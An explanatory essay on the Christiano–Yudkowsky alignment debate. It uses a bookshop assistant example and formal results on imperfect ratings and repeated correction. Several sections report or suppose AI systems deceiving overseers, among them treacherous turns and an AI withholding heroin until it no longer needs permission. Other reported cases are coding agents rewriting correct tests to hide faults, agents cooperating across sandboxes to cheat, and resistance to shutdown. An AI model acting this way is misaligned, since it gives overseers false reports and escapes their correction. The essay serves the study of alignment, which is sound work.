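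Compression has a smaller role in Schmidhuber's written work. In his *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), the agent tries to earn rewards from outside, and when these are rare it studies the world because the knowledge may help it earn more of them later. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) treats expected compression progress as a way for a learning system to tell which tasks or data are worth its time. Outside rewards would give such an agent a reason to leave the encryption device alone, but during the long stretches without them, the device might still be the most interesting thing in its world.

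Yudkowsky thinks experts miss options like this because people look for normal plans that they would like. People who hope for art and science, for example, don't look for a machine that encrypts zeros. He adds that people attached to a noble goal may have trouble accepting the objection even after someone points it out.

### Good behaviour that stops being good

A context disaster has almost the same structure as an unforeseen maximum. Here the smaller set contains the options open to the AI during development, and the larger set contains those open to it once it is more capable. The designer has also watched the AI behave well, so she isn't relying on her imagination alone.

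In Arbital's version of the smile story, the AI can at first make people smile only by doing its work well. Later it controls some simple robots and discovers that tickling also makes people smile, and the programmers correct it. Then it reads Wikipedia and learns about heroin, which is another way to make people smile.

Let a<sub>1</sub> be the action that scores highest on U among the AI's early options, and a<sub>2</sub> the one that scores highest among its later, wider options. Zero is again the baseline. In simplified notation, Arbital's conditions are:

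- **E<sub>overseer</sub>[V | a<sub>1</sub>] > 0.** Early on, the overseer expects the AI's behaviour to turn out well.
- **E<sub>agent</sub>[V | a<sub>1</sub>] > 0.** The AI expects the same, so it has nothing to hide.
- **E<sub>agent</sub>[V | a<sub>2</sub>] < 0.** Later, the AI picks an action that it can see is bad by the overseer's standards. It does so because the action scores highest on U.

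The AI's goal stays the same throughout, and only its options and knowledge grow. The last condition also separates a context disaster from a blunder, because an agent in a context disaster knows what will happen. An agent that starts a fire because it doesn't know that paper burns has made a factual mistake, and smarter agents make fewer of those.

If the middle inequality is reversed, the result is what Bostrom called a treacherous turn. The AI already expects the eventual outcome to be bad for the overseer, and it behaves well in the meantime so that nobody changes its goal. Arbital's fuller version distinguishes V up to the turn, which the AI expects to be positive, from V over the whole future, which it expects to be negative. In the smile story, the AI remembers how the programmers responded to the tickling and infers that they would respond the same way to heroin. It therefore gives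 nobody heroin until it no longer needs their permission.

Arthur has no motive to do this, because he doesn't care about tomorrow's ratings. A treacherous turn requires a goal that extends beyond the next correction. A wider range of options can lead to disaster without such a goal, so it is the more serious threat to Christiano's argument.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attempt to produce a treacherous turn on purpose. Agents learned by trial and reward in simple environments with a stand-in for a human observer, and the rewards favoured a turn. No agent developed one, though the researchers could easily plant one by tampering with the training data or giving the agent examples to imitate. So small agents don't seem to become treacherous readily, even when treachery is rewarded. But these agents probably couldn't reason about what an observer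 wanted, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can.

### Plan C

Plan C for Hugh's bookshop is a small example of a context disaster. Hugh rents a storage unit for his spare stock, and plan C would move the boxes into the shop's boiler room. Hugh rates the plan 8 because it would save rent, but Arthur knows that the boiler gets hot enough to set the boxes on fire.

| | Hugh's rating | True value |
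|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 6 | 6 |
| **Plan B** | 3 | 10 |
| **Plan C** | 8 | −50 |

Arthur takes plan A until he is clever enough to think of plan C, then switches to it. Hugh's rating rises from 6 to 8, while the true value falls from 6 to −50. Hugh's records show steady or improving work until the day of the fire.

Christiano and Yudkowsky could both accept this table. They disagree about whether Arthur would ever take plan C, which depends partly on whether he can find it. Suppose only one plan in 10,000 is both harmful and misleading enough that Hugh would rate it above 6. If Arthur considers 100 plans, he has about a 1% chance of finding at least one of these. If he considers 10,000, the chance is 63%, and at 100,000 it is over 99.99%. This calculation assumes the plans are independent, which real plans are not. It also ignores that plan C has to beat the best honest plan, which improves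 as Arthur searches. Still, even if an overseer misjudges only one plan in 10,000, a wide enough search will probably find one of those plans.

The choice of plan also depends on what Arthur is searching for. If he wants the plan that Hugh will rate highest on reading it, he takes plan C. If he wants the plan that Hugh would rate highest if he understood it as well as Arthur does, he takes plan B, because that better-informed Hugh would rate the plans 6, 10 and −50. Hugh then avoids both the fire and the waste. Christiano's definition is closer to this second version, since his Hugh understands the situation and has hours to think. But Arthur still has to learn what the better-informed Hugh would say, and if he learns it from the real Hugh's ratings, he learns that plans like C get an 8 rather than −50.

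In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky imagines developers training an agent to get high ratings from people much less intelligent than it is. By default he expects it to "hack" those people, who are "not secure systems". He also gives an example of how a rating can miss what matters. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, so it is easy to train an AI to write one. It is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. Christiano agreed that this was a hard problem. He proposed using a smarter overseer that could see some of the agent's thinking, together with methods for finding the situations in which the agent would behave worst. He saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either.

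In the comments under Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano might disagree about whether advanced agents will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thought they would, and he took Christiano to think they wouldn't, because approval-directed agents don't work that way. Yudkowsky bet that even approval-directed agents would take a maximum somewhere once their designers filled in the details.

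Arthur's rule in the 2014 essay tells him to take the action with the highest expected rating, so his choice depends heavily on how many actions he compares. If he compares a dozen plans that a sensible shop assistant might have suggested, plan C is probably not among them. But a short list doesn't rule out plan C if Arthur is a neural network, because training is also a search. It repeatedly adjusts the network towards whatever scored well.

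### Plans that nobody can list

Hugh might try to protect himself by listing everything Arthur could do. When an overseer can't do this in some domain, Arbital calls the agent cognitively uncontainable there. A beginner can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. A perfect player of noughts and crosses is containable, since anyone can learn to play perfectly and draw every game. The player is no longer containable if it can get onto the internet and offer a passer-by $20,000 to punch its opponent.

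If Arthur only writes order lists, he is like the program that can't touch the board. Giving him access to the shop's email account could make him impossible to contain, even if he became no smarter.

In strong cognitive uncontainability, the agent relies on facts that the overseer doesn't know. The overseer then can't recognise that a plan would work even after reading it, just as the medieval householder couldn't tell from a sketch that an air conditioner would cool his house. This is a worse problem for Hugh than failing to think of a bad plan, because he could still reject such a plan when Arthur proposed it. Hugh did read plan C, but he rated it 8 because he didn't know about the boiler.

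An agent can't find a way to do everything. Nobody expects even a brilliant one to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry, because people know the rules of chemistry very well. They know much less about what will persuade a person or crash a market, and clever people still find new ways to do both.

Hugh can also have last year's Arthur check the plans. That version is only a little less clever than this year's, and he may well know about boilers. If each generation checks the next, no overseer faces an agent far smarter than itself. This is a good answer to plan C as long as last year's Arthur is trying to help. If he is waiting for a treacherous turn of his own, he may say that the boiler is fine. And if Arthur's ability jumps suddenly, last year's version may understand the new plans no better than Hugh does.

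### One ban after another

Once Hugh finds out about plan C, he can forbid it, but *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why this may not help much. In its example, programmers build an AI to make people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. When the programmers penalise that, it turns to cocaine. When they penalise all the prohibited drugs, it starts to design a new one. When they penalise forcing drugs on people by any route, it plans an advertising campaign to make people want heroin. After one more penalty, the AI goes back to helping landladies take out the rubbish, and all seems well until it is too capable for anyone to edit. It then thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates.

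The replacement resembles the banned option because whatever made the banned option score well usually makes similar options score well too. Arbital predicts this when the AI is searching for something, the domain is too rich for anyone to describe all the similar options, and the AI has no complete account of what people value there. Noughts and crosses isn't rich enough, since anyone can check all nine squares. Chess is rich enough, but a chess program has an exact definition of a win, so nobody has to keep patching it.

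People behave like this when a law punishes only what it literally describes. After Britain began taxing bricks by number in 1784, brickmakers made bigger bricks, and Parliament later charged double for large ones. The second rule was fairly effective because brickmakers could change little about a brick except its size, but there are many more ways to get round a rule about happiness.

A program doesn't need great intelligence to find a way around a new rule. A comment under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes Eurisko, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used to design fleets for a naval wargame. Eurisko won a tournament in 1981 with a swarm of slow, heavily armed ships, and the organisers changed the rules to favour agile fleets. Its next fleet sank its own damaged ships to stay agile, and won again.

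The same discussion covers the idea that an AI could learn the missing bans from examples. People would show it many bans, and it would infer others, such as a ban on imprisoning small children. This is more plausible than it once looked, because language models have been trained on a vast amount of text about what people object to. But the AI in the smile story also knew that its programmers would object to heroin. It needed to care about the objection as well as predict it, and examples might instead teach an AI to manipulate the people who supply them.

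Christiano accepted most of this as a criticism of AIs that pursue an explicit goal with a list of exceptions. He called that design "totally doomed" and thought reasonable developers would be working on other designs. He also suspected researchers who dismissed the problem often meant the same thing. He and Yudkowsky agree that patches fail on a goal-directed agent but disagree about whether Arthur would need them.

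Patches that only postpone a failure may do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that the AI becomes more powerful during the delay, so the eventual failure is worse than an early one would have been. Their argument assumes that failure is certain, a premise Christiano would reject.

### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

Some aspects of a smarter agent's behavior are predictable. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't predict its exact moves, or they would have been as good at chess as it was. But they knew it would try to win, and they had good reason to think it would play well. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes this situation, in which people can predict the result better than the moves. The term comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found he couldn't write convincingly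 about a mind greater than his own.

Suppose that at each turn you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves. A second machine, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random, using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that it has found something you missed and that your position is worse than you realised, whereas if RandomBlue makes the same move, you conclude that chance has helped you.

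Arthur's plans may surprise Hugh and still turn out well, just as a strange move by Deep Blue delighted IBM. This supports Christiano's prediction when the agent is competent, the overseer knows its goal, and the overseer wants that goal reached. All three conditions hold in chess, where a win counts however odd the moves. In the bookshop, Hugh knows that Arthur looks for high ratings, so he can be confident that he will rate a surprising plan highly, but not that the shop will survive it. In the smile story, we can likewise be very sure that the agent will produce a great many smiles, but not that the outcome will be good.

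Surprise can even be a warning. Hugh probably rates ordinary plans fairly well because he has had plenty of practice with them. He has had little practice with strange plans, so he is most likely to be mistaken when he gives one an unusually high rating.

### Foreseeing a failure without naming it

Yudkowsky says that designers can foresee unforeseen maxima, which sounds like a contradiction. Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* recommends looking for problems by analysis before they appear. Some problems arise only when an AI passes a certain level of ability. Reading the AI's thoughts before then wouldn't always reveal these problems, because the AI may not yet have formed the bad intention. But if nobody can list the bad options, it isn't obvious what the analysis should find.

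An author can believe every sentence in her book and still apologise in the preface for the mistakes that must remain. She expects errors but can't point to one, since she would have corrected any she saw. A designer can likewise expect that there are bad options he hasn't thought of, so the view is consistent. But the author can estimate her error rate from her earlier books, while there are no earlier superhuman agents to judge from, so Yudkowsky has to rely on general arguments and on cases such as Schmidhuber's, in which a capable person overlooked something.

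A prediction that something unspecified will go wrong is also hard to refute, because the failure could still come later even if the agent has behaved well so far. A commenter on the page about foreseeable difficulties made the related complaint that many of these problems had no explicit model, and that nobody had clearly described a level of ability at which a particular gap in our understanding would lead to catastrophe. The commenter thought such a description would show what the problem was and why it mattered.

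Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* partly meets this demand by tying problems to abilities. For example, an AI might resist its off switch once it knows that it is a computer with an off switch and can plan across many domains towards a goal. It might manipulate people once it has a realistic model of their psychology. Researchers can look for these abilities, so a prediction that mentions them is easier to disprove. A reader objected, however, that Yudkowsky moves between extremely powerful agents and agents that are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. The difference matters for Arthur because an all-powerful Arthur wouldn't misunderstand Hugh by accident, while one with mixed abilities would have more trouble hiding a fire.

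### Danaher's objection

A natural response is to test an AI in a closed environment and release it only if it behaves well. John Danaher, a law lecturer in Galway, called this the safety-test objection. Bostrom's answer was that an AI that wants to get out will behave well during the test, a problem he called the treacherous turn.

Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares this answer to a move in the philosophy of religion. Many philosophers think that apparently pointless suffering, such as that of a deer dying alone in a forest fire, is evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little to say that the suffering is pointless. Critics think this reasoning would also undermine ordinary moral judgments. Someone who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree should surely help, but a sceptical theist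 can't rule out that the child's suffering serves some greater good.

Danaher thought the treacherous turn might create a similar problem. If an AI can pretend to be stupid, a dangerous one might already exist. His examples were Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM computer that won a television quiz. He declined to choose between two responses, which were to dismiss the idea as absurd and go on trusting careful tests, or to accept it and shut down AI research altogether.

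Yudkowsky accepts that good behaviour in the short term can't rule out a treacherous turn, just as five-dollar bills from a con man don't show that he'll honour a billion-dollar deal. He denies that this leads to general scepticism. We expect a con man to have a warm handshake because it so obviously helps him, but it takes a much more strained story to explain malaria as the work of a kindly God. Yudkowsky also allows for other kinds of evidence, such as a record of the AI's thoughts that it can't erase, which might let developers catch its first thought of hiding them.

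Tests still have some value even if the con man comparison holds. Suppose that of 1,000 AIs, 800 are safe, 100 would misbehave during testing, and 100 would pass every test and misbehave later. Testing removes the 100 that fail, so the share of safe AIs rises from 80% to 89%. More tests would not raise it further. How much this matters depends on how many AIs are able and inclined to pretend. It would have been absurd to suspect Watson of pretending, because it had no way to form plans about the people testing it. That reason doesn't apply to a later system that can form such plans.

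Tests can miss plan C even if Arthur isn't pretending. He behaves well in a test because plan C isn't available to him there. Hugh could build a more realistic test, a simulated shop in which Arthur controls everything, and see whether it burns down. But the simulated shop will burn down only if somebody thinks to include the boiler.

### How far the argument fits today's agents

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the agent pursuing a proxy hard enough to find where it differs from what the overseer wants. Coding agents sometimes do this. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes agents that kept notes from earlier sessions in which repairing a test had been the right thing to do. The agents were then given cases in which a correct test had caught a real fault in a program's safeguards. In one such case, five models hid the fault in 33 of 60 runs with notes and in none of 15 without them. Agents rewrote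 correct tests to expect the faulty result, or changed the input so that the fault didn't show. After ten earlier repair sessions, no Claude model that hid a fault did so by deleting a test or one of its checks, so an overseer who looked only for missing tests would have found nothing wrong.

This resembles plan C, since the work passes and hides a danger. But the agents hid that fault only when their notes had taught them a habit, which looks more like overapplying a lesson than searching for the highest score. The link with ability is also inconsistent. On tasks that no honest solution can pass, the notes increased cheating more in newer models than in older ones of the same family, but in the strongest model, Fable 5, the rate rose only from 18% to 19%.

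There is less evidence for the lasting goals that a treacherous turn requires. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack cooperated across sandboxes, but they were cheating on a test. Neither the cheating nor the hidden faults require a goal that outlasts the task.

The argument assumes that the agent is competent enough to think of harmful options its overseer hasn't considered, and to carry them out. Agents with internet access and permission to run programs work in domains far richer than chess, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that they already meet this assumption some of the time. Investigators could reconstruct what those agents had done, which suggests ordinary uncontainability, in which people understand the plan once they see it, but not yet the strong form.

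The argument also requires the overseer to overrate some harmful actions and then fail to correct them in time. People do overrate bad work, as the flattering ChatGPT update and Greenblatt's experience show. But they have usually been able to correct it afterwards, and no agent is known to have made itself impossible to correct.

Christiano can point to that record, but Yudkowsky doubts that it will last. Yudkowsky (2015) compared building a safe superhuman AI on the first try to building a space shuttle that blows up if one O-ring, a rubber seal, is at the wrong temperature. He thought Christiano didn't share his sense that enough minor faults add up to certain death, but he admitted that he might be caricaturing their disagreement. The comparison is to *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after an O-ring failed on a cold morning. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after several earlier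 flights, all of which had landed safely.

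## Mathematical models of imperfect ratings and repeated correction

Hugh will make mistakes when he rates Arthur's plans. Some mistakes only waste Arthur's ability, while others make a clever Arthur more harmful than a dull one. Researchers have proved several results about which mistakes have which effect, and about what it takes for an overseer to correct mistakes as they appear.

### Picking the best-rated of 1,000 plans

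Suppose Arthur thinks of 1,000 plans for the bookshop and picks the one Hugh rates highest. Hugh's rating of a plan is U = V + X, where V is the plan's true value and X is the error in his rating. The values follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors follow the same distribution and are independent of the values, so Hugh is as likely to overrate a bad plan as a good one. An average plan leaves the shop at the baseline of zero.

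If Hugh's ratings were perfect, Arthur would take the most valuable of the 1,000 plans drawn from this curve, which would be worth about 3.2 on average. With Hugh's errors, the ratings have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so they are √2 times as spread out as the values and the highest rating is about 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to this spread, so on average half of a high rating is value and half is error, and the plan Arthur takes is worth about 2.3.

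Hugh expected 4.6 and gets 2.3, but that is still well above the baseline, and a smarter Arthur serves him better. If Arthur considers a million plans, his choice is worth about 3.4, against 4.9 with perfect ratings. The chance that he picks a worse-than-average plan is 1 in 1,001 with 1,000 plans and about one in a million with a million plans. Even if Hugh's errors are three times as large, the best-rated of 1,000 plans is worth about 1.0. This is very close to Christiano's prediction, since the smarter agent wastes part of its ability but almost never does harm.

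### When a few errors are enormous

A bell curve practically rules out enormous errors. People's heights roughly follow one, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Wealth follows what statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution, and some people are many thousands of times richer than average. Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x increases. This means that the chance multiplied by e<sup>tx</sup> grows without limit for every positive t.

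Suppose the chance that Hugh overrates a plan by more than x is 1/x², for every x from 1 upwards. Among 1,000 plans, the largest error is typically about 30, because 1,000 × 1/30² is roughly 1. The true values still lie mostly between −3 and 3. Arthur therefore nearly always takes the plan that Hugh overrated most, which is worth about as much as a plan picked at random. A wider search makes this worse:

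| Plans considered | Value with perfect ratings | Value with bell-curve errors | Value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| **1,000,000** | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider an agent that accepts any option rated above a threshold t, and calculate how the expected value of the accepted options changes as t rises.

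- **Heavy-tailed error.** The expected value falls back to the average over all options, so the selection achieves nothing. The proof requires that error and value are independent, that value has a finite average, and that the error is subexponential, a slightly stricter condition than heavy-tailed. Very high values must also be much rarer than very large errors. Precisely, for some p above 1, t<sup>p</sup> times the chance of a value above t must become negligible next to the chance of an error above t.
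- **Light-tailed error.** The expected value rises without limit. Error and value must again be independent, and value must have a finite average but no upper limit. The chance of an error above t + 1 must become negligible next to the chance of an error above t, as it does on a bell curve.

The name comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Despite the word "catastrophic", Hugh ends up at the baseline on average, not below it. But about half of Arthur's individual choices are now worse than the baseline, compared with one in a thousand before.

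Developers who train chatbots on people's ratings usually add a penalty for straying from the original model, measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can also fail if the rewards are heavy-tailed. For example, if rewards follow the 1/x² curve used earlier, a chatbot could behave exactly like the original except that one reply in 100,000 scores more than a million. Those replies would add at least 10 to the average score but only about 0.00015 to the KL divergence, so the penalty would barely increase. An overseer who read a few hundred replies would be unlikely to see one. The proof shows that such a chatbot is possible, but Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely produce something else.

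Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, the programs that predict people's ratings during training. When they used the larger one to score 16,000 replies from a chatbot, the scores came close to a bell curve. Random strings of text gave a less clear result. The results are mildly good news for Christiano, but they don't explain why other researchers have measured true quality falling as ratings rise. That shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent, and Kwa and colleagues suspect they aren't independent.

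Dependence can do a lot of damage even when the errors look harmless. Suppose Hugh rates excellent and terrible plans perfectly but is erratic about ordinary ones, those worth between −1 and 1, where his errors have a standard deviation of 2. At every level of value, his errors average out to zero. Yet a rating above 5 is more than 10,000 times as likely to come from an ordinary plan as from an excellent one. As Arthur's search widens, the expected value of his choice approaches 1 and goes no higher. (Kwa and colleagues, whose example this is, give the limit as 0, but the better ordinary plans keep an advantage that raises it to 1.)

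### When the ratings leave something out

Hugh's errors so far have been bad luck, since harmfulness itself didn't raise a plan's score. It can do so if his ratings ignore something he values and Arthur can trade it away for a higher score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses the example of a system that recommends posts on a website. The system's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the posts, and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four quantities, and in this version none can fall below zero. Because attention and screen space are limited, the sum of their squares can be at most 100.

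Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers tell the system to raise only revenue and engagement. Suppose the website starts with plenty of diversity and well-being because it shows posts in chronological order.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
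| **Start** | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| **Best point** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| **Later** | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| **End** | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system helps users at first and then undoes that benefit. In the last step, it gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being, worth 2 points, to raise the proxy by 0.14. The website ends up 1.9 points below its starting level, so its users would have been better off without the system, or with a weaker one that got stuck halfway.

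Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can go as badly as anyone cares to imagine. Choose any level of value, however low. An agent that pushes an incomplete proxy as far as it will go ends up below that level if these conditions hold:

- **Everything counts and everything costs.** The overseer's total value rises continuously with each attribute, and so does the demand on limited resources.
- **The proxy is incomplete and fixed.** It rises continuously with each attribute it includes, omits at least one, and never changes.
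- **Nobody can have it all.** For any level of value, the achievable states at least that good form a compact set, one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, if an agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.
- **There is a long way to fall.** At least one omitted attribute can drop low enough.

The third condition is fairly ordinary. It holds if value and resource use are each a sum over the separate attributes, if each added unit of resources adds less value the more of an attribute there already is, and if the resources needed to raise an attribute by one unit never fall close to zero. In the website example, the fourth condition limits the damage, because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. An omitted attribute such as the safety of a town's water can drop much further.

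The proof requires the things omitted from the proxy to compete for resources with the things in it. Without that competition, Arthur may never have a reason to get rid of something Hugh likes but forgot to mention, such as the smell of old books. The proof doesn't require the agent to be malicious, or the overseer to approve of anything that looks bad.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the overseer can avoid this failure by changing the proxy at regular intervals. At each update, she tells the agent to raise the attributes for which an extra unit of resources adds the most value. On the website, these are revenue and engagement at first. Once all four attributes reach 5, an extra unit adds the same value whichever attribute it goes to, and the designers should stop. The guarantee holds only if the agent changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates, and if it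 is efficient, meaning it never reduces an omitted attribute without increasing the proxy. An inefficient agent might destroy most of the diversity for a small gain in revenue before anyone could react. In that worst case, the best the overseer can do is switch it off immediately. She also has to know what she values at each update, and the agent must not interfere when she changes its goal.

### How much an overseer would have to explain

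If gaps in the proxy cause the problem, designers could try to leave fewer of them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much designers would have to specify. The paper considers a very capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about. It calls a result catastrophic if the result falls below a safety threshold, which is set no higher than what an agent that knew nothing would achieve. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world.

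Let I be the information, in bits, that the objective contains about what the designer wants. To keep the expected result at or above the threshold s, the designer needs

I ≥ (1/p) × D(s, ε)

Here ε is roughly the value that comes from pursuing an arbitrary goal, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to reach if it tried. D measures how far apart s and ε are, as the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with those probabilities. The designer has to describe safe outcomes and enough alternatives in case the first ones can't be reached.

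Whether this requirement is practical depends on the values put into the formula. If s is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the designer needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than a typical phone photo. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. They suggest that describing a single outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that a designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

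They also assume that the designer's opinion of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. In an extended version, the agent can generalise perfectly within a group of similar outcomes but not between groups. A person who learns that Hugh doesn't want his shop burned down can guess that he doesn't want it flooded either. Language models can make that guess too, so the estimate may be much too high for them.

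The theorem only partly applies to Christiano's Arthur, because Hugh rates Arthur's actions before seeing their results, though past results may still influence those ratings.

Marklund and colleagues offer a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer provides, an agent can do better than one that knows nothing if it optimises the right objective by the right limited amount. The only requirement is that some of the policies that look equally good to the ignorant agent are actually better than others. Developers can limit optimisation by keeping a model close to its original version or by stopping its training early. They would then be deliberately choosing underperformance, and would have to guess where to set the limit.

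### The price of learning from mistakes

A fixed objective is the worst case for Hugh, who can go on correcting Arthur for as long as the shop survives. Christiano later tried to state exactly when such correction is enough. He calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only the average over a long period counts. Three quantities describe it:

- **ρ** is the most that one decision can cost, assuming that every later decision is good.
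- **k** is the number of decisions the agent makes before the overseer can retrain it on the results of an earlier one.
- **T** is the total number of decisions.

Christiano aims for a total loss of order ρk√T, compared with an agent that always does what the overseer wants. To see where this comes from, if Arthur makes a million decisions, we can replace them one at a time with the ideal agent's, starting from the last. Each replacement changes the result by at most ρ, and the total loss is the sum of these million small changes. If Arthur never learned anything, the loss could be as large as ρT.

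Learning reduces it. After each decision, gradient descent moves the model's settings by a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss on that decision. Let η set the size of the steps, D be the distance from the starting settings to the best fixed ones, and G be the steepest slope the model meets. Each step reduces the squared distance to the best settings by at least 2η times that decision's excess loss, minus η²G². The squared distance begins at D² and can't go below zero, so adding up all T steps gives

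total excess loss ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

Steps that are too small make D²/(2η) large because the model takes a long time to reach good settings, while steps that are too big make ηG²T/2 large because the model changes too much in response to single examples. The sum of the two terms is smallest when η = D/(G√T), where it equals DG√T. The slope G grows in proportion to ρ, and a delay of k decisions multiplies the loss by at most about k, which gives a bound proportional to ρk√T.

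Suppose Hugh moves his shop online and Arthur recommends a book to each visitor. A bad recommendation costs at most $10, and Hugh's corrections take effect 100 decisions later. Leaving out constant factors, the bound is:

| Decisions | Total loss | Loss per decision |
|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | $100,000 | $10 |
| **1,000,000** | $1,000,000 | $1 |
| **100,000,000** | $10,000,000 | 10 cents |

After 10,000 decisions, the bound is no help, because Arthur couldn't have lost more than $10 on each one anyway. Over more decisions, the total keeps growing but the loss per decision shrinks towards zero. Visitors' tastes may change and Arthur may recommend the wrong books for a while, but he learns from his mistakes, which cost little, and Hugh doesn't have to foresee any of them.

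### What the bound needs

The derivation assumes that every step brings the model closer to the best settings, apart from a little overshooting. That is true if the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so that going downhill always leads towards the bottom. The loss of a neural network has many dips, and a model can settle in a poor one. Nobody can prove the same bound for neural networks, but Christiano expects something similar to hold. He argues that if gradient descent can't find the best settings, this holds back well-behaved and badly behaved models alike. The experiments he knew of broadly agreed with the theory.

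A correct objective matters more. The calculation assumes that Hugh can tell how good each decision was. If he systematically prefers recommendations that are 50 cents worse than the best ones, retraining makes Arthur better at giving those. Over a million decisions this costs Hugh $500,000, half the bound on the cost of learning. Over 100 million decisions it costs him $50 million, five times the corresponding bound. The bound per decision shrinks with experience, but the cost of the flawed ratings stays at 50 cents per decision. All the results about flawed proxies therefore still apply when the stakes are low.

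The bound is also useless if a single decision can be ruinous. If the shop is worth $500,000 and Arthur can think of something like plan C, which burns it down, then ρ is $500,000. With the same delay and a million decisions, the bound is $50 billion, which is 100,000 times the value of the shop. Shortening the delay doesn't help, because even with k = 1 the first mistake can destroy the shop before Arthur is retrained.

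Arthur could also lengthen the delay by tampering with his own training, but Christiano's definition of a low-stakes setting excludes this. In such a setting, AIs can't quickly corrupt the training process or take resources from people, and if they try, retraining changes their behaviour before anything irreversible happens. Christiano doesn't claim that the real world is like this. He chose the setting because it separates the search for a good objective from the problem of catastrophes, and he thought that solving the easier problem would be real progress.

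### The first critical try

Yudkowsky expects the condition to fail when people first run an AI system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that they must align that system correctly on the "first critical try". They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but the lessons have to carry over to a system that is capable of killing everyone when the earlier ones were not.

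Yudkowsky gives a rough calculation of how many problems might appear too late for developers to observe them reliably. At some level of ability, AIs will start to deceive their developers by making their behaviour look better than it is. If deception is typical in how early it appears, about half of the other problems will appear only after it has begun, when developers can no longer trust what they observe. Researchers could deliberately produce some of these problems earlier in a laboratory, but Yudkowsky thinks this works only if they predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work on the real problems.

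In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith ties the critical try to the first point at which AIs have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower everyone if they tried. He notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing. They practise in similar situations with lower stakes. In May 1969, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a landing craft to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon, two months before Apollo 11 landed. Such rehearsals work well because the Moon's gravity is the same in the rehearsal and the landing, but an AI may be able to tell a rehearsal from the real thing and behave differently.

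*Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) draws its examples from failed missions. NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when engineers sent it a software update in November 1982 to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. In terms of Christiano's bound, a single routine decision made k infinite.

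NASA lost the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapour leaked into the pipes during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics and had learned from earlier probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced those eleven months. Yudkowsky thinks the change from today's AIs to a superintelligent one is far bigger than a probe's move from a test chamber into space, and that people understand AIs much less well than NASA understood the probe.

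Christiano accepts that there may be a point of no return. But in a passage that a commenter quotes under Yudkowsky's essay, he complains that Yudkowsky often slides from "you have to get it right on the first critical try" to "you can't learn anything beforehand". Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks, another researcher quoted there, adds that AIs may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch them and improve their methods.

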